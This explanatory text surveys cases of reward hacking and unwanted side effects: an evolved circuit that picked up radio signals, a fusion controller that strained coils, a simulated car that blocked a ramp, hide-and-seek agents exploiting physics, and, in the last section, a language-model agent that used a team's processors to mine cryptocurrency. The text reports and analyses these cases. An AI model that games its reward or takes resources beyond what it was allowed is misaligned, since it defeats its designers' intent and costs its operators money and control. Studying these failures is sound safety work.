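Some of the other circuits also scored well, but they did not oscillate properly. On an oscilloscope, their output measured only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

A running computer gives off weak radio waves, which produce a tiny alternating voltage in metal strips they reach. The evolvable motherboard had many such strips, the printed tracks that connect its switches. A voltage this small would normally drain away through whatever the track was connected to, but here the track led to an open switch with an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of at least 100 million ohms. Very little current could leak through, so enough voltage remained for the transistors to amplify. Selection had already favoured amplification, because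 any increase in amplitude raised the score. Once the output passed 10 millivolts, the measuring equipment could register its frequency, and the larger frequency term began to count towards the score.

If the signal the circuit picked up was close to the 25-kilohertz target, its waves were about 12 kilometres long. A circuit-board track is a very poor aerial for waves of that length, so the near-perfect insulation and the amplification mattered a great deal.

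Under the scoring formula, a circuit that picked up radio waves could score almost as high as a real oscillator. The equipment converted frequency to voltage, with 25 kilohertz giving 3 volts, so a steady signal at the target frequency would add 3 to the score. If the program also counted amplitude in volts, a real oscillator at 100 millivolts would score 3.10, and a picked-up radio signal at 50 millivolts, steady at the same frequency, would score 3.05. The 2-millisecond window covers 50 cycles at 25 kilohertz, and a signal that stayed steady for that long received the full score for steadiness even if it drifted afterwards. The program measured only the circuit's output, so the source of the signal did not affect the score.

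A longer window would have caught the drifting signals, but a circuit that picked up a steady tone from a computer would still have passed. To reliably exclude circuits that relied on outside signals, the program would have had to test them in varied surroundings, for instance with the computers in a different room or behind a metal screen.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. They confirmed the high impedance in many of the circuits that did not oscillate. When someone brought a hand near the board, the output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell if the person was earthed. This shows that the circuits responded to very weak electrical influences from outside, but not that computers supplied the signal. Switching the computers off and seeing whether the output stopped would test that directly.

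Popular accounts are more definite than the researchers' own. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, reports that exhaustive testing identified one long track as the antenna. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) attributes the behavior to a single circuit, but the researchers refer to "some circuits". Dharna and colleagues give the circuit a near-perfect fitness score, but the researchers claimed only that such circuits achieved high fitness.

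Layzell and Bird also found evolved circuits that relied on other parts of the laboratory, and some of these findings rest on firmer tests. In earlier experiments by Layzell, some circuits needed a connected oscilloscope because current flowed to earth through it. Unplugging the oscilloscope stopped the circuit, and a simulation worked when it included a resistance in the oscilloscope's place. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. With the iron off, they started again only if the program reset the board and set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30 percent, so an engineer could not simply copy even the successful circuits onto another board.

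### A charger that served the task and a signal that defeated it

The robot's designers wanted it to keep moving without hitting walls, and charging its battery let it do that for longer. The circuit was reward hacking, by the definition used for the CoastRunners boat, because it got a high score without doing its intended job. It was supposed to generate its own 25-kilohertz signal, but it relied on a radio signal it picked up and would produce nothing once the transmitter was gone.

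The timing also differs. The robot lost a few steps of score at the charger and made up the loss over the next 45 steps. The signal from the computers raised the circuit's score in the same 2 milliseconds, with no initial loss. Strictly speaking, the circuit used a resource that nobody had offered it but did not seek one for later. The trial was too short for a circuit to improve its position early on and benefit afterwards.

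The radio was useless as the oscillator its designers wanted, but it pleased them as research, and Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor". Bird and Layzell argue that it was only the second device to construct its own sensor by a process like natural evolution. The first, in their view, was an apparatus that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Pask trained it by giving it more electric current when it responded as he wanted. In about half a day the threads grew into a structure that could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. The reward was itself a resource, because the extra current allowed more thread to grow.

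### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce nearly the same incentive to survive. Many tasks end a trial early when something goes wrong, and a trial that has ended earns no more reward, so the final state has a value of zero in the Bellman equation. If the controller expects positive rewards from continuing, anything that keeps the trial going is worth all of that future reward, even though the reward function has no term for survival.

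Designers often add such rules for convenience. For the simulated humanoid that learned to slide on its hips, Dharna and colleagues explain that the standard task stops when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. The rule saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the good steps before it. It also means the robot must stay upright to keep earning reward, and the sliding gait appeared only after researchers removed the rule.

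A reward function can also encourage a robot to drain its battery. If the robot loses a point for every step until it finishes a job, and the trial ends when the battery is flat, then draining the battery stops the losses. Whether a controller learns to preserve its energy supply therefore depends on both the sign of the reward and the rule for ending a trial.

The evolved robot's fitness score gave every step equal weight, so it had no equivalent of the low discount factor that made recharging a poor choice for the can-collecting robot.

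Evolution and reinforcement learning also find the charger differently. The patch covered about 3 percent of the arena floor, but with 100 networks in each generation, some were bound to cross it by accident and so live longer. A reinforcement learner must also come across the charger by accident, but it can then adjust its estimates within a single life, working backwards from the reward to the steps that led there. Floreano and Mondada thought such learning during a robot's life might overcome their trouble with obstacles. They also cite a comparison by Lisa Meeden, who trained a similar robot with both methods to seek or avoid a light. The methods produced complementary solutions, and she too favoured combining them.

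The circuit is a less direct guide to how reinforcement-learning controllers behave, because evolution could rewire the hardware itself, and the switches and tracks had no fixed purpose. A reinforcement-learning controller usually works with sensors and motors chosen by someone else, so one that can only tilt a panel cannot build an aerial. Bird and Layzell add that a simulation would not have produced the radio either, since a programmer must decide in advance which outside influences reach the circuit and would not have thought to include the computers on the next bench. A controller trained entirely in simulation can likewise learn to use only the influences its programmer included.

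The weakness in the scoring does apply to reinforcement learning. Layzell's program was meant to reward oscillators, but it scored the voltage measured at the output, regardless of what produced it. A reward based on a sensor likewise depends on the reading and not on its cause. If the controller can change the reading without doing the job, training may reinforce that behavior.

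## A fusion controller that used the wrong coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Physicists build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion as a source of energy. If the plasma touches the wall, it loses its heat and can damage the vessel, so a controller has to keep adjusting the currents in the magnetic coils around the vessel.

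In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published a reinforcement-learning controller that did this on a real machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers, later recalled that an early version had held the plasma with coils meant for another job, which strained the machine. Measurements support the claims about the controller's performance. The story about the coils comes from Riedmiller's memory, though the published paper describes very similar behaviour.

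### What the coils do

The Swiss machine is the Tokamak à Configuration Variable, or TCV. Its vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide, and its coils can hold plasmas of many different shapes. The controller sets the voltages on 19 coil circuits:

| Coils | Circuits | Usual job |
|---|---|---|
| Ohmic (OH) | 2 | Driving current through the plasma |
| Inner poloidal (E) | 8 | Positioning and shaping the plasma |
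| Outer poloidal (F) | 8 | Positioning and shaping the plasma |
| In-vessel (G) | 1 | Fast vertical corrections |

The ohmic coils work like one winding of a transformer. A changing current in them induces a voltage around the ring, which drives a current through the plasma. But the poloidal coils also run around the ring, so they induce some voltage when their current changes. Engineers usually assign the two jobs to separate coils, although the physics does not require it.

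Physicists often want a tall, narrow plasma because it holds its heat better, but such a plasma is unstable. Once it drifts up or down, it keeps moving faster in that direction. In one TCV experiment, the instability grew at a rate of 1.4 kilohertz, so a small uncorrected displacement would nearly triple in about 0.7 milliseconds.

Engineers conventionally calculate a schedule of coil currents in advance and add separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to tune these loops to keep them from interfering with one another, and may have to redo much of this work for a new shape.

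### One reward for the whole machine

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the separate loops with one neural network. It reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the experiment's targets, and sends 19 voltage commands 10,000 times a second.

The group trained the network in a simulator called FGE because training on the machine would have been impractical. An experiment lasts a second or two, and the team could make only a few attempts before waiting another week. FGE treats the coils as electrical circuits and calculates the plasma's shape from the balance between its pressure and the magnetic force on it. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

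The reward combines several targets, such as the plasma's outline, its position and its current. For each target, the program turns the error into a score between 0 and 1. It then merges the scores with a function that gives most weight to the worst of them. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one such function, a weighted "smooth maximum":

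$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for target $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and α is a negative number. With equal weights and α = −5, scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of about 0.35, compared with 0.73 for a plain average. A controller therefore gains little by perfecting the plasma's current while its shape is wrong.

The simulation also stops early and gives the controller a large negative reward if, for example, a coil exceeds its maximum current. Degrave and colleagues report that their policies learned to stay within such limits.

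To prepare the network for the real machine, the group added sensor noise and delays to the simulator and varied the plasma's resistance and pressure from run to run. It then ran the network on TCV without further training. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network after 87 milliseconds. In the main demonstration, the plasma's current was typically off by 0.62 kiloamperes and its outline by 0.75 centimetres, well within the group's goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The group calculated the outlines from magnetic readings, a method that typically agrees with camera images to within a centimetre.

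### What Riedmiller remembered and what the paper records

Riedmiller told the coil story in a 2023 interview with the podcast TalkRL. The physicists in Lausanne had doubted that a neural network could match a control system they had spent years designing. When a controller first kept the plasma stable, they were surprised, partly by how it had done so. It used coils that "were not meant to keep the plasma", which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. An engineer would have avoided this, but the DeepMind team had not known it was a problem. The physicists asked the team not to use the method again because they feared something would eventually break.

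He did not name the coils, give a date or put a figure on the strain. The published paper does not mention the physicists' astonishment or their request, but it describes a similar behaviour, in general terms in the text and more fully in the caption to a supplementary figure. When the reward did not include a term for keeping the currents in the two ohmic coils similar, the controller tended to use the E coils to produce the same effect as one of them. This caused electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the group added such a term in later experiments.

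These two accounts probably describe the same thing, since both involve coils doing another coil's job, an unwanted load on the machine, and a later change to the training. If so, Riedmiller's recollection of the behaviour is well supported, but he is the only source for the fear of breakage and the physicists' reaction. Neither account includes a measurement of the strain, so we cannot tell how close the machine came to damage.

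Dharna and colleagues write instead that the team removed the coils from the action space and retrained the controller. They cite the interview, but there Riedmiller mentions only a constraint: "Do not use the coils in that way." The controller then found another policy. Removing the coils also fits poorly with the paper, which describes a network controlling all 19 coils and says the team fixed the problem by changing the reward. Dharna and colleagues also credit Riedmiller with a remark about reinforcement learning "exploiting everything it can". That remark seems to be the interviewer's, since the next speaker answers "Exactly" and continues Riedmiller's account.

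### A cost that the reward left out

The controller could use the E coils to help sustain the plasma's current, and the resulting forces did not lower its reward. Engineers had installed the ohmic coil to sustain the current, but training did not favor it for that reason.

The limits on coil current did not prevent this, because a combination of currents can cause problems even when every coil is within its own limit. The force between two coils depends on the product of their currents, so reversing one current turns a pull between them into a push without bringing either coil nearer its limit. The machine's builders would know which combinations its supports can bear, but a reward function based on the plasma and limits set for individual coils do not include that knowledge.

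The omission may have been avoidable. Felici's slides for a talk, *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), list the monitoring of "coil current and force limits" among FGE's modules. The reward components they list include coil currents, the difference between the ohmic currents, and a penalty for excessive voltage, but no term for force. The slides do not establish that the force module was available when the group trained the early controllers. If it was, the group lacked only someone who knew that the coil forces mattered.

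Adding one term to the reward can make a large difference. Suppose policy A uses the E coils in place of an ohmic coil, policy B does not, and A controls the plasma slightly better. The scores in this example are invented, and the reward combines them using the smooth maximum with equal weights and α = −5.

| Policy | Shape | Plasma current | Ohmic balance | Reward without balance term | Reward with balance term |
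|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Without the balance term, training favours A because its reward is 0.05 higher. With the term, A's reward falls sharply because the function gives most of the weight to the worst score. Under a plain average, A would still score lower, but the gap would be smaller, at 0.67 against 0.87.

A penalty for the eventual damage would not have worked as well. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, and the controller takes 10,000 steps a second, so a penalty counts for 37 percent of its full weight after a hundredth of a second and less than 0.01 percent after a tenth of a second. Metal fatigue builds up over many experiments, but each training run simulates at most one second, so the penalty has to apply to the force at the moment the coils produce it.

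The strain was a side effect, like the can-collecting robot driving over network cables. The controller used equipment it already had access to, and its reward function did not penalize the resulting strain. It did hold the plasma, so this was not reward hacking of the kind seen in the boat race. It was also not resource-seeking in the strict sense, because the coils helped immediately and the controller was not storing up an advantage for later.

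In the same project, the controller also used its freedom in a way that Degrave and colleagues welcomed. When they asked only for a steady position and current, without specifying a shape, the controller made the plasma round. A round plasma does not have the vertical instability, so the controller had made the plasma easier to control. This is a form of environment reshaping, and the group considered it a good solution because they had no preference about the shape. They had also left the choice of coils open, but it turned out that they did care which coils the controller used.

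### Three ways to repair it

Taking the E coils away from the controller would have stopped the behaviour, but they make up half of the 16 coils that position and shape the plasma in TCV, and the purpose of the project was to produce unusual shapes. The group did remove a coil in another experiment. For the pair of plasmas, they disconnected the G coil on the machine and disabled it in the simulator, because those plasmas did not need its fast corrections. The controller did need the E coils, and the problem was that it also used them for an extra purpose.

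The group's own fix, a reward for keeping the ohmic currents similar, leaves every coil available. They also used a reward to deal with a fault in the power supplies. When a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage, the supply can stick at zero. The group found this hard to model, so they rewarded the controller for keeping currents away from zero, and it learned to request a high voltage and cross zero quickly.

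The ohmic repair relies on the difference between two currents, which is only a proxy for force. A policy could keep the two currents equal and still load the structure through some other combination of coils. Penalizing the calculated force would be more direct, and the machine would not need a sensor for it, since Tracey and colleagues point out that reward terms can use quantities that are hard to measure. They also note that the program does not compute the reward during a real experiment. A penalty can therefore train the network to avoid strain, but it cannot correct the network's behavior if the network meets conditions that training did not prepare it for.

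A hard limit can intervene if it acts on the machine as well as in the simulator. Ending a simulated run when a force grows too large would discourage the behaviour, as the limits on coil current did for excessive currents. But this affects only training, and Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", in which control of the plasma fails. For machines that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler backup controller or an interlock. For the coil problem, that layer would have to calculate forces from all the coil currents together. It would also have to act carefully, since cutting a coil's power during an experiment could send the plasma into the wall.

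For TCV, the best approach would probably be to penalize force during training and also set a force limit on the machine that is rarely triggered. The penalty would lead the controller to learn other coil combinations. Removing the E coils would be the worst option, because the machine could no longer do much of what it was built to do.

### Machine limits in later controllers

After the first paper, Tracey and colleagues improved shape accuracy by up to 65 percent in simulation, cut the time needed to learn new tasks by at least two thirds, and tested the upgraded controllers on TCV. By then the task included the fix for the coil problem. A slide in Tracey (2023), *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the shape targets that the controller must match "whilst maintaining OH coil current stability".

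Other groups have since applied the method to other machines, and they handle the coils differently. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for DIII-D, an American tokamak nearly twice the size of TCV. Its reward has three parts, for the plasma's outline, its centre and its X-point, a place where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out. Each part is worth 1 at zero error and 0.1 at 8 centimetres, and the simulated run ends if the error exceeds 16 centimetres. None of the three parts penalizes coil use. The action space does restrict the controller somewhat, because the experiment involved only the machine's small poloidal coils, according to a researcher quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. Without access to the ohmic coils, the controller cannot shift work between them and the others, but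 it can still load the coils it has in ways the reward doesn't account for.

By 2026 some designers were writing machine limits into the training task. *Praxist* (2026) includes a simulated task modelled on MAST-U, a British spherical tokamak. Every half a millisecond the controller adjusts 12 coil voltages by adding corrections to a planned schedule, under hard limits on how large the corrections can be and how fast they can change. The run ends at once if a coil exceeds its limit, the plasma touches the wall or the plasma's current is lost. Starting from the engineers' schedule should make the controller less likely to swap the coils' roles wholesale, because it begins with the intended roles and the limits restrict how far it can depart from them.

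But these are limits on single coils, and TCV had those too. The *Praxist* task also swaps coils, this time deliberately. The researchers reconstructed a conventional controller for comparison, and they acknowledge that their version steadies the plasma vertically with a fast coil called PX, while the controller on the real machine uses a pair called P6. The swap does no harm in a simulation, but on the machine, someone would have to check whether PX and its supports could take the load.

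More tokamaks are likely to get learned controllers. Two papers from August 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U*, apply reinforcement learning to another spherical tokamak. DeepMind is also working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building the SPARC tokamak. Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* reports that engineers are evaluating hybrids of conventional and learned control to improve reliability and let operators follow what the system is doing. Operators who can see which coils the controller is relying on might notice a bad combination that no one thought to penalize in the reward.

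## Simulated cars that block a ramp and players that seize the furniture

The fusion controller misused coils inside its own machine, but a controller that shares a space with other machines or people can also raise its reward by changing what they are able to do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks to drive a simulated car, and the larger networks parked it on a highway ramp so that other cars could keep up their speed. At OpenAI, simulated hide-and-seek players had no use for ramps themselves, but they dragged them to the edge of the arena and locked them there to keep their opponents from using them.

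Both studies used only simulations, with simplified drivers and physics. A trial with 100 cars on a Tennessee highway gives some idea of how engineers set up a traffic controller for a real road.

### A car that stays on the ramp

In the merging task, a ramp joins a highway that already carries traffic. The simulated human drivers follow a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. They go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network sets the acceleration of the car on the ramp, based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

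Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as short commutes with little speeding up or braking. For training, they deliberately replaced commute time with the cars' average speed. Faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. They then trained networks whose number of adjustable weights varied at least a hundredfold.

The smaller networks merged the car onto the highway, and the cars already there slowed a little to make room. The larger networks stopped the car and kept it on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake for a merging car, but it also raised the average commute time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

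Some invented numbers show how both averages can rise together. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second while one car stands on the ramp. The average speed is

$$\frac{20 \times 25 + 1 \times 0}{21} \approx 23.8 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the car merges and all 21 slow to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. Blocking the ramp scores 3.8 higher.

The same choice can also be measured by average commute time over a one-kilometre trip. After a merge, every car takes 50 seconds. With the ramp blocked, 20 cars take 40 seconds each, and the last one takes as long as the controller holds it. The two averages are equal if that car's trip lasts 250 seconds. If it lasts longer, blocking is worse than merging, and each extra second widens the gap. By contrast, a stationary car lowers average speed by about 1.2 metres per second, whether it has stood there for ten seconds or an hour.

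A short wait on the ramp can be good policy. If the car waits for a gap, merges without slowing anyone, and finishes its trip in 100 seconds, the average commute is only about 43 seconds. Traffic engineers put signals on busy ramps for this reason. A controller rewarded for short commutes might also hold the car for a while, but the delay would reduce its reward. Under the speed reward, the car should merge only if traffic afterwards stays above 23.8 metres per second, which may never happen on a crowded highway.

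The result also depends on the number of cars on the highway. With four instead of 20, blocking and merging would both give an average of 20 metres per second. Pan and colleagues likewise attribute the behaviour to highway cars greatly outnumbering those on the ramp.

Stopping the car is reward hacking, and it also reshapes the environment, because the car gives up its own speed to keep the highway clear. A controller that counted only immediate reward would gain nothing by stopping, because braking lowers the average speed at once and the benefit comes over the following seconds, as the other cars avoid slowing down.

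### Why the larger networks did worse

Pan and colleagues call the change from merging to blocking a phase transition, meaning that at some threshold the behaviour changes abruptly, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops. They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. The true reward fell in five cases, four of which involved a phase transition. Three of those four were traffic tasks. One flawed traffic reward, which gave too little weight to smooth acceleration, did no harm.

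For the merging task with the speed reward, the group collected 23 trained policies and labelled seven problematic. This proportion is not a failure rate, because one researcher assigned the labels by comparing each policy's true reward with the others', and the group left out any policy that seemed ambiguous. They chose a very small network, with a single hidden layer of four units, as an example of acceptable driving.

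Pan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more often. The results fit that pattern, but parking a car doesn't take a large network. If every controlled car starts on the ramp, even a network with four units could block it by always braking. The small networks therefore probably failed to discover this behavior during training, and might have found it with a different training run or method. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks are not always more capable, so they also varied how precisely the car could set its acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward, which supports their general claim but does not explain the jump.

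A designer who had recorded commute times would have caught the problem easily, because average speed and the true reward were negatively correlated in the merging task. This was the only task in the group's correlation tests with a negative correlation. The tasks with positive correlations are more worrying, because some of them still led to reward hacking, and a designer who compared the proxy with the true reward early in training would have found that they agreed.

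Sometimes nobody can measure the true reward, so the group also tried to detect bad policies from their actions alone. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of the trusted small network in the same situations. For the merging task, a detector based on the average difference gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than a good one 53 or 55 percent of the time, depending on the formula, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector based on the range of differences reached 71 percent. Later researchers have used the same traffic simulation to test ways of preventing the behaviour.

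The reward calculation that favours blocking would be the same on a real ramp, but the simulation does not show that a trained policy would keep a physical car parked there while other drivers queued behind it and passengers could take the wheel. Slightly longer waits at hundreds of ramps would be much harder to notice than a blocked ramp, which would be obvious to everyone on it.

### A hundred cars on a real highway

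*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the controllers that Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues built for a trial on Interstate 24 near Nashville. As of 2023, the trial was the largest deployment of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. The cars drove a stretch of about four miles and controlled only their speed. They received information about the traffic ahead from a central server and did not communicate with one another.

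The aim was to reduce stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, one driver brakes, the driver behind brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backwards until cars stop for no apparent reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb the wave. Jang and colleagues cite a physical experiment in which 21 people drove on a circular road until such waves formed. When a hand-written controller took over one vehicle, variation in speed fell by 50 to 80 percent and fuel consumption by 20 to 40 percent.

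For Interstate 24, the group used models of fuel consumption to build the reward. They developed one controller that set the car's acceleration and another that worked through its adaptive cruise control, and they used the cruise-control version in the trial. For the acceleration version, they list five costs:

- the energy used by the controlled car and the line of cars behind it
- the controlled car's acceleration
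- the gap to the car in front
- any use of a rule that makes the car speed up when the gap becomes too large
- any use of a rule that makes the car brake when the gap becomes too small

Two of these choices discourage the trick from the merging task. A car that stopped while the car ahead drove on would soon exceed the maximum gap and have to accelerate. Because the energy used by the cars behind also counts, a car gains less from saving fuel when doing so makes them use more. However, none of the five costs measures journey time.

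The training simulator had one lane and no ramp, so a controller could not learn to block a ramp there. It could learn a milder version of the same behaviour, which was to drive slowly and hold back every car behind it. Up to a point, slower cars use less fuel. The group compared several controllers in simulations where 4 percent of the cars were automated. Each range in the table covers two versions of the software that suggested target speeds.

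| Simulated traffic | Controller | Fuel per mile | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | Low-speed | 25–29% lower | 28–34% lower |
| Free-flowing | Combined | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Stop-and-go | Low-speed | 18–23% lower | About 2% lower |
| Stop-and-go | Combined | 17–23% lower | About 2% lower |

The low-speed controller saved a lot of fuel in stop-and-go traffic and barely slowed anyone down, but on an open road it saved fuel by making the whole line of cars drive much more slowly. The group avoided this slowdown by combining the low-speed controller with a high-speed one, which left free-flowing traffic almost as it was. They could see the problem because they measured speed and throughput (the number of cars that get through) alongside fuel economy. They used these simulations to choose the controllers for the road.

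Control systems do not always exploit a loosely written reward. In an earlier simulation of a California freeway, the group rewarded each controlled car for minimising energy consumption, which a car could do best by parking. But with 10 percent of the cars under control, average fuel consumption fell by 25 percent and throughput did not drop.

A real highway has several lanes, so drivers stuck behind a slow car can overtake it. This limits the harm a controller can do and probably also limits how much fuel it can save. Someone would have to time the cars waiting to join the highway to see whether the ramp problem occurs there. The trial's central server used average speeds over stretches of highway 500 to 800 metres long, and these were about three minutes out of date. Such data suit a planner that suggests speeds, but if engineers used them as a reward, a queue on a ramp might not affect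 the reward at all.

### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The parked car limited other people's movement as a by-product of a badly chosen average, but in hide-and-seek, limiting the other side is part of the game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition alone would lead simulated players to use tools.

Each game had one to three hiders and up to three seekers, in an arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. A player could move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place. Only members of the team that locked an object could unlock it.

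At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. The reward function had no term for boxes or ramps. Its only other term was a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The players trained against opponents of about their own ability, so each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

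| Strategy | Team | Games played so far | What physical robots would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training | Wheels or legs |
| Building shelters | Hiders | 25 million | Boxes they can move and fix in place |
| Climbing in with ramps | Seekers | 100 million | A way to drag and climb a ramp |
| Locking ramps away | Hiders | 110 million | A lock the other team cannot open |
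| Riding on boxes | Seekers | 380 million | A source of thrust other than the floor |
| Locking every box | Hiders | Later | Enough locks and enough time |

The hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Seekers eventually learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to counter this by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation time and locking them there.

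Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. Then the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it across the arena to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted that the players would build forts but had not predicted box surfing. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its simulation allowed some of the strategies.

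The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter. This worked less well for small teams, which often ran out of time. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

### Tools and simulator errors

Building a shelter, using a ramp and hiding that ramp from an opponent are ordinary uses of objects, but box surfing works only because of how the researchers defined movement in the simulation. A player moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground, so if it stands on a box and holds on, the force moves the box too.

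A wheeled robot could not move a box while riding on top of it and gripping it. Its wheels would push the box backwards and the robot forwards, but with the robot holding the box, the two forces would cancel and neither the robot nor the box would move. A drone could tow the box, because its propellers push against the air. The physics engine was therefore calculating the effect of a force that these players should not have had.

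Baker and colleagues list box surfing among several ways players exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Some hiders ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. Real robots could do this too, since it breaks no law of physics. Pan and colleagues report that, without the penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run from the seekers endlessly. In their own video game experiment, they rewarded a simulated plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting little. Some policies exploited a more obvious software bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

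Even the legitimate strategies depend on features of the simulation that a real workshop would lack. A player can fix a box to the floor with a single command, and no amount of pushing will move it, whereas a physical seeker might shove the shelter over.

Trial and error on physical robots would also take far too long. If each game lasted a minute, 25 million games would take about 48 years, and 380 million would take more than 700. In simulation, a typical training run reached the ramp-locking stage in 34 hours. If physical robots ever adopt such strategies, they will therefore probably have learned them in simulation, where designers can look for them first.

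Varied surroundings also mattered. With random walls, all six stages appeared, even with one player on each team and a fixed number of boxes. When the researchers removed the walls and put the players and objects in the same places every time, only two stages appeared. A designer who tests a reward function in one simple, fixed room might therefore conclude that it is harmless, although training in more varied rooms would lead to very different behaviour.

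### Denying objects to the other team

Unlike the evolved robot, which sought out its charger because it needed the energy, the hiders had no need to climb the ramps they moved. Locking a ramp helped them only because the seekers could no longer use it. This is a form of resource-seeking in which a team takes control of equipment to keep it from someone else.

The hiders' early moves are clearly instrumental. No player receives any reward during the first 96 steps, so anything a hider does in that time can bring it reward only later. Hiders also give up no reward by seizing the ramps during this period, whereas a warehouse robot would normally have to interrupt the work it is rewarded for to move equipment out of another robot's reach.

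This behaviour also appeared in a simpler arena with one enclosed room, where players could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them and then blocked the doors with boxes. One hider sometimes fetched the ramp while another passed a box to its teammate.

In another version, food sat in the middle of the arena, and hiders earned extra reward for eating it while out of sight. The hiders built their shelter around the food. When eaten food was replaced elsewhere in a central square, the shelter had to enclose the whole square. The hiders managed this when the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, and learned it three times faster when it was a sixth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. Enclosing the food seems to have been worthwhile, or at least learnable, only when the area was small enough.

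All these games set one team against another. In hide-and-seek, every point for the hiders is a point lost by the seekers, so obstructing an opponent is as good as making progress. Most machines that share a building have separate jobs and earn no reward when another machine fails. Baker and colleagues did not test whether such machines would also lock up shared equipment. The nearest practical case might be delivery robots from rival companies that use the same lift or charger, especially if their owners reward them for finishing before their competitors.

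In one game, the seekers earned 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the three hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the two seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. This was a very effective way to protect the hiders' reward, because two immobile seekers are much easier to enclose than 50 scattered pieces of food.

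The researchers had given hiders a penalty of −1 for going too close to the walls after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. Without it, the hiders learned the trap in half the time, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long. The hiders still trapped the seekers, but did so from the middle of the arena, using a long box to push them into the corner.

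## A language-model agent that diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency

The hide-and-seek players could only move, grab and lock objects. An agent built on a language model can do much more, because the model writes commands and a computer runs them. In *Let It Flow*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describe training such an agent to write software. During this work, an agent used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations for a digital-currency network in return for a chance to earn coins.

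The agent acted only through software, but it used physical processors and electricity. The team write that the mining took computing power away from training and raised their costs. It happened on working servers, not in a simulation, and nobody wanted it. The team describe their evidence, which was firewall alerts and logs, but did not publish it, and they don't say how many incidents there were or how many processor-hours or how much money they lost.

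### What the team rewarded

The model they were building, ROME, has 30 billion adjustable weights. The team first trained it on a large body of code and text, including code from public repositories. They then trained it on recorded work sessions by stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude, fine-tuned it on roughly a million worked examples, and finally applied reinforcement learning.

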